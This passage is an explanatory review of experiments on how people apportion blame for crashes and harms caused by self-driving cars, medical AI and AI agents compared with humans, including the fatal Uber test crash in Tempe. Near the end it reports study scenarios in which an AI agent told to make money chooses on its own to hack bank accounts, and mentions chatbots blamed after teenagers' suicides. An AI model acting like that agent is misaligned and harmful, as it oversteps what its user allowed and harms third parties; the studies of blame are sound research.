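The self-driving car was blamed significantly more than Brad and DeShawn, but the gap between it and Bonnie could have been due to chance. More judges also assigned at least half of the fault when the driver was Bonnie than when it was Brad, so she seems to have faced some prejudice too. A comparison between a machine and a human therefore depends partly on which human people have in mind.

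The second experiment, with 436 other judges, was about damages. This time the victim was a 31-year-old programmer injured on a pedestrian crossing. The taxi company accepted full liability, and the two sides had already settled his medical bills and lost wages, so the judges only had to decide how much he should get for pain and suffering. He had a stiff neck, sometimes severe headaches, and a hand that went numb when he worked at a computer for long.

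About a fifth of the judges didn't name a figure, many because they wanted more information. The others awarded an average of $330,000 if the taxi was driving itself and $256,000 if a person was driving. But a few very large awards raised both averages, and the median was $100,000 in both groups. The clearest difference was in how many judges awarded nothing, which was 21 when a person was driving and 9 when the taxi drove itself.

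To limit the influence of the largest awards, Rachlinski and Wistrich took the fourth root of each one before comparing the groups. The difference remained statistically significant (p = .007). Converted back into dollars, the average fourth roots are about $116,000 for the self-driving taxi and $81,000 for the human driver.

Judges who identified as Republicans accounted for much of this gap. Their average award was $365,000 against the self-driving taxi and $172,000 against the human driver, while the Democrats' averages were $430,000 and $409,000. But only 86 of the judges said they were Republicans, and party made no difference in the experiment on fault, so this pattern may not replicate.

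The result on fault is easier to defend than the result on damages. A judge might reason that any driver can be dazzled for a moment, whereas engineers had years to test how their sensors cope with glare. That argument doesn't justify higher damages, because a stiff neck hurts just as much whoever was driving. Rachlinski and Wistrich suggest that the judges' disapproval of the company may have affected the award. Or the judges may have imagined a harder impact from the self-driving car, since human drivers often brake at the last moment. Rachlinski and Wistrich conclude that judges are biased against self-driving cars.

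In a real trial, unlike in the experiment, lawyers for the taxi company would argue its side for days, and an appeal court could review the award. The judges were also imagining a technology most of them had probably never seen on the road. It would be useful to repeat the experiment with judges in Phoenix or San Francisco, where robotaxis now operate.

### Experiments that found no difference

Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, found no double standard in three studies with 628 people in total. In their stories, a person and a machine acted independently of each other and both contributed to some harm on the road, in medicine or in a military operation. Each either followed or broke a norm, a rule about how someone in that position ought to act.

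Participants put more blame on the machine or person that had broken a norm, and the increase was about the same for both. In the third study, the more participants blamed one, the less they blamed the other, regardless of which was the machine. Meier and colleagues conclude that people hold machines to the same moral standards as humans when they see the machines as acting on their own.

This is good evidence that people can judge a machine even-handedly when somebody has plainly done wrong. It is weaker evidence against the small gap in the other experiments, because the three studies averaged about 200 people each, which may be too few to detect an effect of d = 0.16. Putting a person and a machine in the same story may also encourage participants to treat them alike.

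In at least one simpler experiment, described by Rachlinski and Wistrich, people blamed a human driver and a self-driving car equally. They read a fictional newspaper article in which either the driver or the car crashed and killed a passenger. In another version, the driver or car saved a man with a blood clot in his lung by rushing him to hospital. Readers praised the car more than the driver for this, so they weren't simply hostile to self-driving cars.

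### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in how much participants were told about fault and in whom they rated. A positive d in this table means more blame for the machine's side.

| Experiment | What the story settled about fault | Whom people rated | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franklin and colleagues, first study | The driver made a mistake | The driver | 0.34 |
| Franklin and colleagues, second study | The driver made a mistake | The driver | 0.31 |
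| Stojilović and colleagues, first rating | Very little | The driver or car | 0.16 |
| Stojilović and colleagues, last rating | Intention, foresight and effort | The driver or car | About 0 |
| Stojilović and colleagues, company | Intention, foresight and effort | The company behind the car | 1.05 |
| Liu and Du | The driver or the system caused the crash | The driver, or the system and its maker | 0.27 |
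| Zhang and colleagues, five stories | Unclear, with others involved | The driver or computer | 0.39 |
| Zhang and colleagues, bus story | Unclear, with others involved | The driver or computer | −0.36 |
| Rachlinski and Wistrich, fault | Taxi and pedestrian both contributed | The taxi company | 0.37 |

People may be more suspicious of machines when a story is vague. That would fit with the gap closing once Stojilović and colleagues supplied the facts, and with Meier and colleagues finding no gap when they made it clear who had broken a norm. But vagueness can't be the whole explanation. The driver in the stories by Franklin and colleagues had clearly made a mistake, and the judges knew exactly why the taxi failed to stop, yet both groups were harsher on the machine.

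Stojilović and colleagues found a larger difference when they asked participants, at the end of the experiment, how much they blamed the company behind the car. Participants gave the company an average of 68.4 points of blame if the car was driving itself and 34.8 if it was a taxi with a human driver. That gap is eight times as large as the one between the self-driving car and the human driver. Participants had already rated the car by then, so some may have first put the company's share of the blame on the car.

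Participants blamed even the injured driver of the other car more when the collision involved a self-driving car (26 points, compared with 21), so they weren't simply moving a fixed amount of blame from one party to another.

The same issue probably explains a disagreement over a 2016 experiment by Jamy Li and colleagues. Stojilović and colleagues cite it as evidence that people blame self-driving cars less than human drivers, while Rachlinski and Wistrich cite it as evidence of the opposite. But the passage that Rachlinski and Wistrich quote is about the responsibility of the manufacturer and the government, so people may well have blamed the car less and these organisations more.

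The form of the question also matters. The judges had to share out 100%, so giving more to the taxi company meant giving less to the pedestrian, while the online participants could blame everybody as much as they liked. Rating an action as hard to justify, as in the Düsseldorf experiment, doesn't necessarily mean blaming the car for it.

A meta-analysis, which averages the results of many studies, could help separate these influences, but nobody appears to have published one on blame for crashes. The closest is Zhou (2025), a review of 162 studies comparing how people respond to an artificial agent and to another person in matched interactions. People attributed less responsibility to the artificial agents, the opposite of the usual result for crashes. But interacting with a machine is very different from reading about one that hit a pedestrian.

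*A systematic review of moral agency in artificial agents* (Tok, Powell and Guellaï, 2026) covers 36 studies, but it treats blame as one of several signs that people see a machine as a moral agent. It doesn't estimate how much more or less blame a machine gets than a human driver for the same crash. Without such an estimate, it is hard to tell how many null results researchers have left unpublished. Journals tend to prefer studies that find a difference, so the true average gap may be smaller than the published figures suggest.

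### The same stories for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

In 2023 Chu and colleagues gave crash stories to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the OpenAI language models that then powered ChatGPT, to see whether models trained on human writing would judge machines the way people do. They started a new chat for each set of answers and treated each chat as a separate participant.

Given Liu and Du's story about a partly automated car, GPT-4 rated the blame on the automated system and its manufacturer at 9.01 out of ten, and the blame on the human driver at 8.30. GPT-3.5's ratings did not clearly differ between them and the driver.

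The next test used four stories by Hidalgo and colleagues in which bad luck, such as a tree falling in front of the car, led to the crash. In the original study, Americans had judged a self-driving car's action to be more harmful, more intentional and less morally right than a human driver's, and had held the car more responsible. GPT-4 also rated the self-driving car's action as more harmful and less right, but it rated the action as less intentional, and in two of the stories it rated the car as less responsible. A common explanation in the models' answers was that a driverless car follows its programming and has no intentions.

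These stories, or discussions of them, might have been in the models' training data, so Chu and colleagues wrote a new one and also tested it on 259 people in China. In it, either a person or a fully automated system is driving a vehicle for a supermarket chain on a cold and windy day. The vehicle swerves to avoid a car that has suddenly changed lanes, goes out of control and kills a pedestrian on the pavement.

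| Who judged the crash | Blame for the machine | Blame for the human driver | Gap | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 6.73 | 5.24 | 1.49 | 0.59 |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.38 | 5.35 | 1.03 | 1.31 |
| GPT-4 | 6.72 | 3.80 | 2.92 | 3.05 |

The effect sizes make the models look far more biased than they were. GPT-3.5 had a smaller gap than the human participants, yet its d was more than twice as large, because a model's answers vary less between chats than people's answers vary between individuals, and a smaller spread makes d larger. The gap in points is a better comparison, and GPT-4's gap against the machine was about twice as large as people's. Both models were tested as they were in 2023, and newer ones may answer differently.

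The 0.59 gap in blame among the human participants is large for these experiments, especially since another car's lane change set off the crash. But as in Liu and Du's experiment, participants rated the automated system together with its manufacturer, so it is unclear how much of the extra blame was for the machine. The gap was about half as large, 0.30, when the same people rated how much the driver or system had caused the death.

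## Who is blamed when a person and a machine share control?

When a person and a machine share control of a car and both make a mistake, people tend to blame the person more. This reverses the usual result for self-driving cars. One likely reason is that nobody inside a self-driving car has to watch the road, whereas the driver of a partly automated car must watch it and can brake. But the reversal depends on who made the mistake, and in the largest experiment it was very small.

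### One mistake or two

*Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020) uses stories about cars with two drivers. The primary driver drives, while the secondary driver monitors them and steps in to correct mistakes. Either can be a human or a machine, which gives four kinds of car. Tesla's Autopilot resembles a machine primary driver with a human secondary driver. Toyota's Guardian, which can override a human driver in an emergency, has these roles reversed.

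The researchers randomly assigned 786 Americans to one of the four cars. Everyone read two stories in which the car killed a pedestrian. In one, the primary driver was correctly staying on course when the secondary driver swerved into the pedestrian, so only the secondary driver made a mistake. In the other, the pedestrian was straight ahead. The primary driver stayed on course and the secondary driver didn't intervene, so both made a mistake. Participants rated on 100-point scales how blameworthy each driver was and how much each had caused the death, and the researchers analysed the two ratings together.

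When only one driver made a mistake, participants rated that driver about 64 points higher than the other. Whether the driver was a human or a machine made no reliable difference.

When a human driver and a machine both made mistakes, participants blamed the human about 17 points more than the machine. They also blamed a machine less if its partner was human.

| The machine's role | Rating with a machine partner | Rating with a human partner |
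|---|---|---|
| Primary driver | 68.0 | 57.2 |
| Secondary driver | 68.0 | 53.4 |

The machine did the same thing in both columns, and both cars had two drivers, so sharing the blame with another driver can't by itself explain the machine's lower rating.

A duty to supervise can't fully explain the result either. Participants gave the machine its lowest blame rating, 53.4, when its job was to monitor a human, although such a duty should have increased the blame.

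Awad and colleagues repeated the experiment four times. In the third study, the drivers had to choose between killing five pedestrians and killing one. The last two studies presented the story as a newspaper article and asked only about blame.

| Study | Participants | Extra points for the human when both made mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Four kinds of car | 786 | 16.9 |
| 2. Cars shared by a human and a machine | 382 | 17.5 |
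| 3. Five pedestrians or one | 389 | 3.6 |
| 4. Newspaper article | 375 | 10.7 |
| 5. Newspaper article, representative US sample | 2,000 | 2.6 |

Participants blamed the human more than the car or its maker in every study, but the size of the gap varied. The fourth and fifth studies had the same design, yet the gap was four times as large among the online workers in the fourth as in the representative sample in the fifth. The fifth study is the best guide to what the American public thinks. Its average ratings were roughly 69 for the human and 67 for the car or its maker.

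Awad and colleagues worry that the public will underreact to faults in partly automated cars. They expect juries not to hold manufacturers liable when a human driver has also made a mistake, which would give companies less reason to improve their cars. They compare this with the period before the 1960s, when people attributed crashes to drivers' errors and manufacturers faced little liability for injuries to occupants. Companies designed cars to protect occupants in a crash only when regulation made them do so. Awad and colleagues think partly automated cars may need similar rules.

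The 2.6-point gap is weak support for that prediction, because a jury that blamed the manufacturer almost as much as the driver would hardly be excusing the manufacturer. Stronger evidence comes from the second study, where participants gave a machine 75.6 points when it drove alone but only 59.5 when a human was supposed to be monitoring it. The representative sample read only about cars with shared control, so we don't know whether the wider public would also blame a machine less when a human is supposed to monitor it.

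### Drivers who could hardly have avoided the crash

In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, Beckers and colleagues examined whether the human driver was in a fit state to react, which Awad and colleagues had not done in their stories. Each of 250 people with driving licences read one of five stories about a driver called Robyn. Robyn's car had been driving itself successfully for a long time when it met a situation it couldn't handle and alerted Robyn to take over at once. Robyn failed to do so, and the car crashed.

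In one story, Robyn had been paying full attention. In the others, Robyn had been looking for a podcast, thinking about dinner, reading the news or daydreaming about a holiday.

Participants recognised that a distracted Robyn was less aware of the road and less able to take control. But those who thought Robyn less able to avoid the crash didn't hold Robyn any less responsible. In the researchers' statistical model, responsibility ratings on a 100-point scale were about 65 points lower for the car than for Robyn, and about 56 points lower for the manufacturer. Participants didn't shift responsibility to the car or the manufacturer even when Robyn's mind had merely wandered.

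Beckers and colleagues consider this unreasonable, because even highly trained pilots struggle to supervise an autopilot for long periods. They argue that a driver's responsibility should match their ability to control the car, and call the mismatch a "culpability gap".

That principle seems too simple. A drunk driver is less able to avoid a crash than a sober one, yet we blame him more because he chose to drink. A driver who reads the news instead of watching the road has also made himself less able to respond. The principle is much more convincing for a driver whose mind drifts because the car leaves him nothing to do, but participants judged him about the same as the driver who was reading.

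The wording of the question may account for some of this. The researchers asked how "responsible" Robyn was and deliberately left the word open to legal, causal and moral readings. Some participants may only have meant that supervising the car was Robyn's job. Many participants wrote that the driver had chosen to use such a car and should have known what it required. About four in five had never or rarely driven one, so they may not have known how hard it is to stay alert.

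### Why Liu and Du found more blame for the machine

Liu and Du also studied partly automated cars, but their participants blamed the automated system and its maker slightly more than the human driver. PropertyCasualty360's *The road ahead for semi-autonomous vehicle crash liability* (2021) reports that participants also thought a victim deserved more compensation if the automation had caused the crash, and that they were more willing to shift part of the fault to others when it was the human driver's than when it was the automation's. Liu and Du therefore warn that the public may overreact to these crashes, while Awad and colleagues warn that it may underreact.

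The results disagree mostly because the experiments were designed differently. In each of Liu and Du's stories, only one party was at fault, whereas Awad and colleagues found their reversal only when both drivers made mistakes in the same crash.

Liu and Du's result is therefore best compared with Awad and colleagues' stories in which only one driver made a mistake. Even then, Awad and colleagues found no reliable difference between a human and a machine at fault, while Liu and Du found a small one. Liu and Du's uneven wording and their joint rating of the system and its manufacturer may explain this discrepancy.

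If participants are told only that the system caused a crash, they may also overlook the driver's failure. In a partly automated car, a driver who does nothing while the system steers into a pedestrian has failed too.

### Manufacturers, governments and passengers

In *Who is to blame for crashes involving autonomous vehicles?* (2020), Pöllänen, Read and colleagues told 396 Australians only that a car had hit a pedestrian crossing the street at an intersection, without saying who was at fault. The car was manually driven, "semi-autonomous" or fully autonomous. Participants then rated how much they blamed each of five parties, from 1 (no blame) to 7 (a lot).

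| Who was blamed | Manual car | Semi-autonomous car | Fully autonomous car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver or user | 5.28 | 5.43 | 2.54 |
| Pedestrian | 4.25 | 3.60 | 3.71 |
| Car | 1.71 | 3.52 | 4.07 |
| Manufacturer | 1.59 | 4.08 | 5.30 |
| Government | 1.79 | 2.63 | 3.43 |

Participants blamed the driver of the semi-autonomous car as much as the driver of the manual car, but they blamed the car, its manufacturer and the government more when the car was semi-autonomous. The five average blame ratings sum to 14.6 for the manual car and 19.3 for the semi-autonomous one, so participants weren't dividing a fixed amount of blame.

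The semi-autonomous car in this study drove itself until it signaled the person to take over, which is closer to Level 3 than to the partly automated cars now on the road. Participants weren't told whether the car had given this signal, so they may have assumed that it had and that the driver ignored it.

The pedestrian died in half of the stories and was unhurt in the other half. The outcome made little difference to blame, except that participants blamed the government somewhat more after a death. Findings about blame for non-fatal crashes may therefore largely apply to fatal ones, though a two-line story about a death is far less upsetting than a real death.

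The user of the fully autonomous car still received 2.54 points, even though the car had no steering wheel or pedals. *Not in Control, but Liable?* (Zhai, Wang and Liu, 2024) reports seven experiments with 2,668 people that compared the owner of a driverless car, a passenger in a robotaxi and a passenger in an ordinary taxi. None of the three was driving, and the vehicle injured a pedestrian in the same way each time. Participants held the owner and the robotaxi passenger more responsible than the ordinary taxi passenger. The pattern appeared in China and South Korea, and whether or not the person being judged was in the car at the time.

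Participants didn't think these people had more control over the driving, but expected them to foresee what might happen if they used a driverless car. Failing to do so would be a fair criticism of someone who sent an unproven car onto the street. The criticism is hard to apply to a Waymo passenger, since Waymo's cars injure people less often per mile than human drivers do.

### The death of Elaine Herzberg

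On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber relied on a safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, to take over in an emergency, though news reports often call the car self-driving. Control was therefore shared, and both the machine and the person failed.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, reconstructed the last few seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

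| Seconds before impact | Uber's system | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Is looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Is looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle | Is looking down |
| 1.2 | Determines that a collision is imminent and holds off braking for a second | Looks up at about 1 second |
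| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and starts to plan a gradual slowdown | Is looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages when Vasquez steers | Turns the wheel |

The car was travelling at 39 miles per hour when it hit Herzberg. Its software never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber hadn't designed it to allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of her earlier movements, so it couldn't detect that she was walking into the car's path. Uber had added the one-second delay to stop the car from braking hard at false alarms.

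Uber's modified Volvo came with emergency braking, but Uber switched it off during tests to avoid possible radar interference. When a British research centre recreated the crash using a dummy, a standard Volvo either stopped in time or slowed down a lot. After Herzberg's death, Uber changed the frequency of its own radar so that both systems could run at once.

Vasquez had been looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show, for about a third of the time the car was moving. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. Vasquez's lawyers disputed part of this account, saying she was looking at a work messaging program on another phone while the show played on the passenger seat, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads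 guilty to endangerment* (2023).

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also found that Uber had contributed by assessing risks poorly, supervising its safety drivers poorly and failing to guard against "automation complacency", the tendency of people to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one, and it rarely checked the videos of what its drivers were doing. The NTSB found that Herzberg also contributed by crossing away from a crosswalk, with drugs in her blood that can impair judgment, and that Arizona contributed by doing too little to oversee the testing.

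Prosecutors charged only Vasquez. The local county attorney's office had worked with Uber, so it passed the case to Sheila Polk, the attorney for a neighbouring county. In a March letter, Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" on Uber's part and sent the case back for further review. The local office charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, as Shepardson reported for Reuters. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Uber settled with Herzberg's family and stopped testing in Arizona, according to Fortune (2019).

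At the sentencing, Vasquez's lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame because it had left her without a second employee in the car. The prosecutor replied that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", NHPR reported. Beckers and colleagues' participants gave much the same reason for holding Robyn responsible.

Prosecutors have also charged the driver of a partly automated car sold to the public. In 2019, a Tesla on Autopilot ran a red light in California and killed two people in another car. The Tesla's driver was charged with vehicular manslaughter, which NHPR describes as probably the first felony case against someone using such a system.

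### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when an automated system fails, people can wrongly hold a human operator responsible despite the operator's limited control over the system. The term compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator absorbs the moral and legal responsibility, but this protects the technology instead of a person. Elish developed the idea by studying several high-profile accidents and the news coverage of them, so her cases illustrate how this can happen but can't show how often it does.

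Some of the experimental results fit. Awad and colleagues' participants gave a machine 11 to 15 fewer points when it shared the car with a human rather than another machine. Pöllänen and colleagues' participants gave the manufacturer an average of 5.30 points of blame for the fully autonomous car but 4.08 for the semi-autonomous one, where a person could take over. Robyn is perhaps the clearest example, since participants blamed Robyn far more than the manufacturer while accepting that Robyn was poorly placed to react.

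But people don't always blame the nearest human. When only the machine made a mistake, Awad and colleagues' participants blamed the machine and put little blame on the human, who had been driving correctly. When both were at fault, they still put a good deal of blame on the machine and its manufacturer. Liu and Du found that people shift blame away from a human at fault more readily than from a machine at fault, which is the opposite of what Elish's idea would predict.

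In the Tempe case, prosecutors charged the nearest operator, Vasquez, which is consistent with the idea of a moral crumple zone. It is less clear that they blamed her wrongly, because she had time to prevent the crash and was in the car to watch the road. The better case for a moral crumple zone is that prosecutors did not charge Uber, which had switched off the Volvo's automatic emergency braking and removed the second employee. Polk did not explain in her letter why Uber had no criminal liability, and she wrote it eight months before the NTSB adopted its full findings on the company's safety failures.

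## Does the pattern hold outside road crashes?

Outside road crashes, people don't consistently judge machines more harshly than people. They tend to judge a machine more harshly when it physically hurts someone by accident. But they are angrier about discrimination by a person than by an algorithm, and when a person and an AI do the same deliberate harm, they blame the person more. Many of the experiments don't involve a death, so they are only indirect evidence about fatal cases.

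### Disasters, police killings and unfairness

The widest set of comparisons comes from Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues' *How Humans Judge Machines* (2021). They wrote dozens of short stories, each with a human and a machine version, and recruited 5,904 Americans online. Each participant read seven or eight stories, either all about people or all about machines, and roughly 150 to 200 participants judged each version.

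In one story, a tsunami is heading for a town of 10,000 people. A politician or an algorithm must choose between saving half of the town for certain and trying to save everyone with a 50% chance of success. When the riskier choice failed and many people died, participants judged the algorithm's decision to be more harmful and less moral than the politician's, though they didn't think it was more intentional. Versions about a forest fire and a hurricane gave similar results.

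But participants also preferred the politician when the gamble succeeded and everybody survived. When the politician or algorithm took the safe option and saved half the town, participants judged the two about equally. The number of deaths therefore can't explain the difference. Participants may have objected to a machine gambling with people's lives. Hidalgo and colleagues suggest that people give a politician credit for trying to do the right thing, but see an algorithm that fails as defective.

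Two other stories involve police work. In one, an officer or an AI sets up an ambush for a drug cartel in a place full of bystanders and the shoot-out kills or injures several civilians. In the other, an officer or an AI vision system mistakes a foreign businessman for a terrorist and shoots him dead when he reaches for his identification. Participants judged the machine's action as more wrong in both stories. The shooting isn't quite a fair comparison, because in that story the shooter "feels threatened". This gives some excuse to an officer who is afraid of dying, but not to a vision system, which can't die.

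The result reversed for unfair treatment. Hidalgo and colleagues described managers, college recruiters and police squads that discriminated against Hispanic, African American or Asian people. Participants generally thought worse of a human who did this than of a machine that did, although the differences were fairly small. They also gave humans more credit for correcting earlier discrimination. A general dislike of machines therefore doesn't explain why people judge machines more harshly in accidents.

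Perceived intention explains most of the difference for unfairness, because participants thought the humans had discriminated more deliberately than the machines had. It doesn't explain the difference for physical harm. Participants judged the algorithm that gambled on saving the whole town more harshly than the politician, even though they thought it had acted no more deliberately.

To describe the pattern across all the stories, Hidalgo and colleagues put ratings of wrongness (W), harm (H) and intention (I) on scales from 0 to 1, and estimated how wrongness depends on harm and intention. Leaving out the constants, their equations are

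Machines: W = 0.345H − 0.168I + 0.303HI

Humans: W = 0.182H − 0.163I + 0.513HI

When an action is completely unintentional (I = 0), going from harmless to extremely harmful adds 0.345 to its wrongness if a machine did it, but only 0.182 if a person did. When the action is fully intentional (I = 1), the same change adds 0.65 for a machine and 0.70 for a person. Harm therefore counts almost twice as much against a machine in accidents, but slightly more against a person in deliberate acts. Hidalgo and colleagues conclude that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes.

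The equations are only a rough guide. Hidalgo and colleagues call one of their assumptions "heroic", because knowing whether a human or a machine acted also changes how harmful and intentional people think the action was. The equations also leave out the kind of harm. Participants rated both the police killings and the cases of discrimination as very harmful and very wrong, but they judged the machine more harshly for the killings and the human more harshly for the discrimination.

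### Less outrage at a biased algorithm

In one of the eight studies in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, 2022), 770 Americans read about a technology company that hired almost no women because the first stage of its screening rated them lower than men. Either a human resources specialist or a self-learning algorithm had produced the ratings. Participants' outrage at the discrimination averaged 73 out of 100 when a person had produced the ratings and 61 when an algorithm had (d = 0.42).

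The difference was smaller (d = 0.26) in a roughly representative sample of 1,503 people in the UK, which is probably a better guide to the general public. Bigman and colleagues also found less outrage at algorithms in smaller experiments on discrimination by race and age.

Participants thought the human specialist was more prejudiced than the algorithm, and this accounted for practically all of the difference in outrage. After Bigman and colleagues adjusted for perceived prejudice, the remaining gap was less than one point. Participants rated prejudice and outrage in the same sitting, so some may have called the specialist sexist because they were already angry. But if the explanation is right, the difference in outrage isn't strictly a double standard, because whether someone dislikes women is relevant to judging their conduct, and people reasonably doubt that an algorithm dislikes anyone.

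Participants were also less likely to hold a company legally liable if its algorithm had discriminated than if an employee had. Stojilović and colleagues found the opposite for road crashes, where people blamed the company far more if the car was driving itself.

Discrimination can also cause deaths. A system that ranks liver transplant patients, like the one in Tuovinen's survey, could unfairly rank a patient too low, and he could die as a result. The results on physical harm suggest that people would judge the system more harshly than a doctor who did the same, but the results on discrimination suggest that they would judge it less harshly.

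### Doctors and medical AI

Patients often say they would forgive a doctor's mistake more readily than a machine's. In interviews for *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography*, women in Sweden were much more willing to accept that a radiologist had missed a cancer than that an AI had. They said people naturally make mistakes, but most of them expected medical technology not to. Two women pointed out that an AI could repeat its error across many patients, while one radiologist could miss only a few cancers in a day. In *Ethical use of artificial intelligence to prevent sudden cardiac death*, another interview study, several patients also said they would be more understanding of a doctor's error.

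Interviews can show how people reason, but they can't measure how much more people would blame an AI than a person after a death. The experiments provide less evidence of a consistent difference. Meier and colleagues found no double standard in their medical stories. Carro and Lagnado (2026) report in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* that Qiao and colleagues found people judged humans and AI systems about equally in health care.

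The result can also depend on what the machine does. In an experiment in *Innocence over utilitarianism* (Sundvall, Drosinou and colleagues, 2023), people judged a robot nurse more negatively than a human nurse for medicating a patient by force. When the nurse refused to use force, people judged the robot at least as positively as the human.

Medical AI often advises a doctor, so a jury may have to judge the doctor. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people acted as jurors and judged a radiologist being sued for missing an abnormality on a scan. One case involved bleeding in the brain, and the other involved an abnormality in the chest, where the delay in treatment led to the patient's death (Medicine@Brown, 2025). Jurors were more likely to find the radiologist culpable if an AI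 had spotted the abnormality.

Telling jurors how often the AI was wrong weakened this effect, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* This reaction is sensible because if an AI raises many false alarms, even a careful radiologist has to dismiss most of its warnings and will sometimes dismiss a correct one. A juror who knows only that the AI was right this time may wonder why anyone would ignore it.

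Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a follow-up with the same hypothetical case. The radiologist reviewed the scan once or twice, and reached the same wrong conclusion either way. Nearly 75% of mock jurors thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care after one review, compared with 53% after two.

Another experiment, with 2,000 American adults, tested whether following an AI's advice protects a doctor from liability (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*). *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated it in the US and extended it to Germany, where courts rely heavily on independent medical experts instead of juries.

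In the story, a doctor treats Ella for ovarian cancer. An AI recommends a standard or nonstandard dose of chemotherapy, the doctor accepts or rejects the advice, and the treatment harms Ella. Participants rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how strongly they agreed that a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same decision. The table groups their average ratings by the dose Ella received.

| Dose the doctor gave | Did the AI recommend it? | US public | German public | German doctors |
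|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Yes | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | No | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Nonstandard | Yes | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard | No | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

For either dose, all three groups gave a higher average rating to the doctor the AI had backed. In the US, the AI's support raised the rating by 0.42 points, and giving the standard dose raised it by another 0.29. The effect of the AI's support is small (d of about 0.26), but it contradicts the common worry that doctors who follow an AI will expose themselves to lawsuits. Among German doctors, the AI's support raised the rating slightly more, by about 0.5 points on average, though only 248 of them took part.

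These experiments show how AI changes the standard for doctors, but they don't show whether people would blame an AI more than a doctor for the same fatal error. *From Assistance to Autonomy*, a 2026 study protocol, cites surveys in which the public mostly held doctors responsible for harm from AI-assisted care, while doctors were more likely to hold developers and institutions liable.

### Military strikes

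Sundvall and colleagues also describe an experiment by Malle and colleagues, in which a human pilot or an AI receives an order to launch a missile strike that could kill bystanders. Participants blamed the pilot more for disobeying the order than for obeying it. They blamed the AI equally for either choice, and they blamed it less for disobeying than they blamed the pilot for disobeying.

This is weak evidence about how people judge civilian deaths, because people judged the AI more leniently for refusing to strike, not for killing anyone. People may also think that a pilot, unlike an AI, has a duty to obey orders. Meier and colleagues found no double standard in their military stories either.

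The comparison is rarely this clean in real cases because, as Tuovinen found, a human operator usually decides to engage. These cases are closer to a crash in a partly automated car than to one in a robotaxi.

### AI agents that choose harmful means

Carro and Lagnado studied AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user with limited supervision. In their first experiment, 50 people read about a user who told an AI to make money, which it did by hacking into bank accounts. On 100-point scales, participants rated the AI's blame at 78 and the user's at 45. They also thought the AI had done more to cause the loss (80, compared with 42).

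In a second experiment, the result reversed if the user had told the AI to hack the accounts. Participants then gave the user 87 points of blame and the AI 47. But it made little difference whether the AI had chosen only the method or had also decided for itself to pursue money and power.

The user and the AI did different things in these stories, so Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles. An AI gave the instruction, and a person did the hacking.

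| Role | Blame for an AI | Blame for a human |
|---|---|---|
| Told the other to make money | 26 | 50 |
| Told the other to hack bank accounts | 57 | 87 |
| Was told to hack bank accounts, and did | 47 | 87 |
| Was told to make money, and chose to hack | 74 | 94 |

When the harm was a hacked bank account, participants blamed a human more than an AI in every role, by 20 to 40 points. In the road-crash experiments that used a 100-point scale, they blamed the AI more, by around 5 points. An important difference is that hacking is deliberate, while most crashes are accidents. Carro and Lagnado also suggest that a person is freer than an AI to refuse an instruction, so a person who complies seems to share the intention behind it.

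One weakness of the comparison is that Carro and Lagnado recruited readers of the swapped stories for a separate experiment, and they were about seven years older on average than readers of the original stories. That seems unlikely to explain gaps this large.

Blame for the user also depended on who else appeared in the story. When Carro and Lagnado added a developer who had skipped security tests, participants blamed the user less but blamed the AI about as much as before. In another version, they described the AI as two components, a language model that made the plan and a tool that carried it out. This cut the user's average blame from 50 points to 28, although the user's actions were the same.

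### Chatbots and suicide

The victims in those stories lost money, and none of them died. However, Carro and Lagnado begin their paper with two American teenagers who died by suicide in 2024 and 2025 after becoming emotionally dependent on chatbots. Their families blame the chatbots and have sued the companies behind them.

The hacking experiments suggest that people will readily blame an AI that does something harmful nobody asked for. But they don't show how people will divide the blame after a suicide, when the user is the one who died. Many people would be reluctant to blame the victim. They might instead blame the company or, as Carro and Lagnado note, ask whether parents or governments should have done more to protect a child.

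Chatbots often have names and personalities, which might also affect who gets the blame. Joo (*It's the AI's fault, not mine*, 2024) tested this in three studies of AI systems that had done something wrong, such as labelling photos of Black people as gorillas. In one study, 180 people divided the responsibility among the AI, its programmer, the company and the government. Participants who thought the AI had a more human-like mind gave it a larger share and the company a smaller one.

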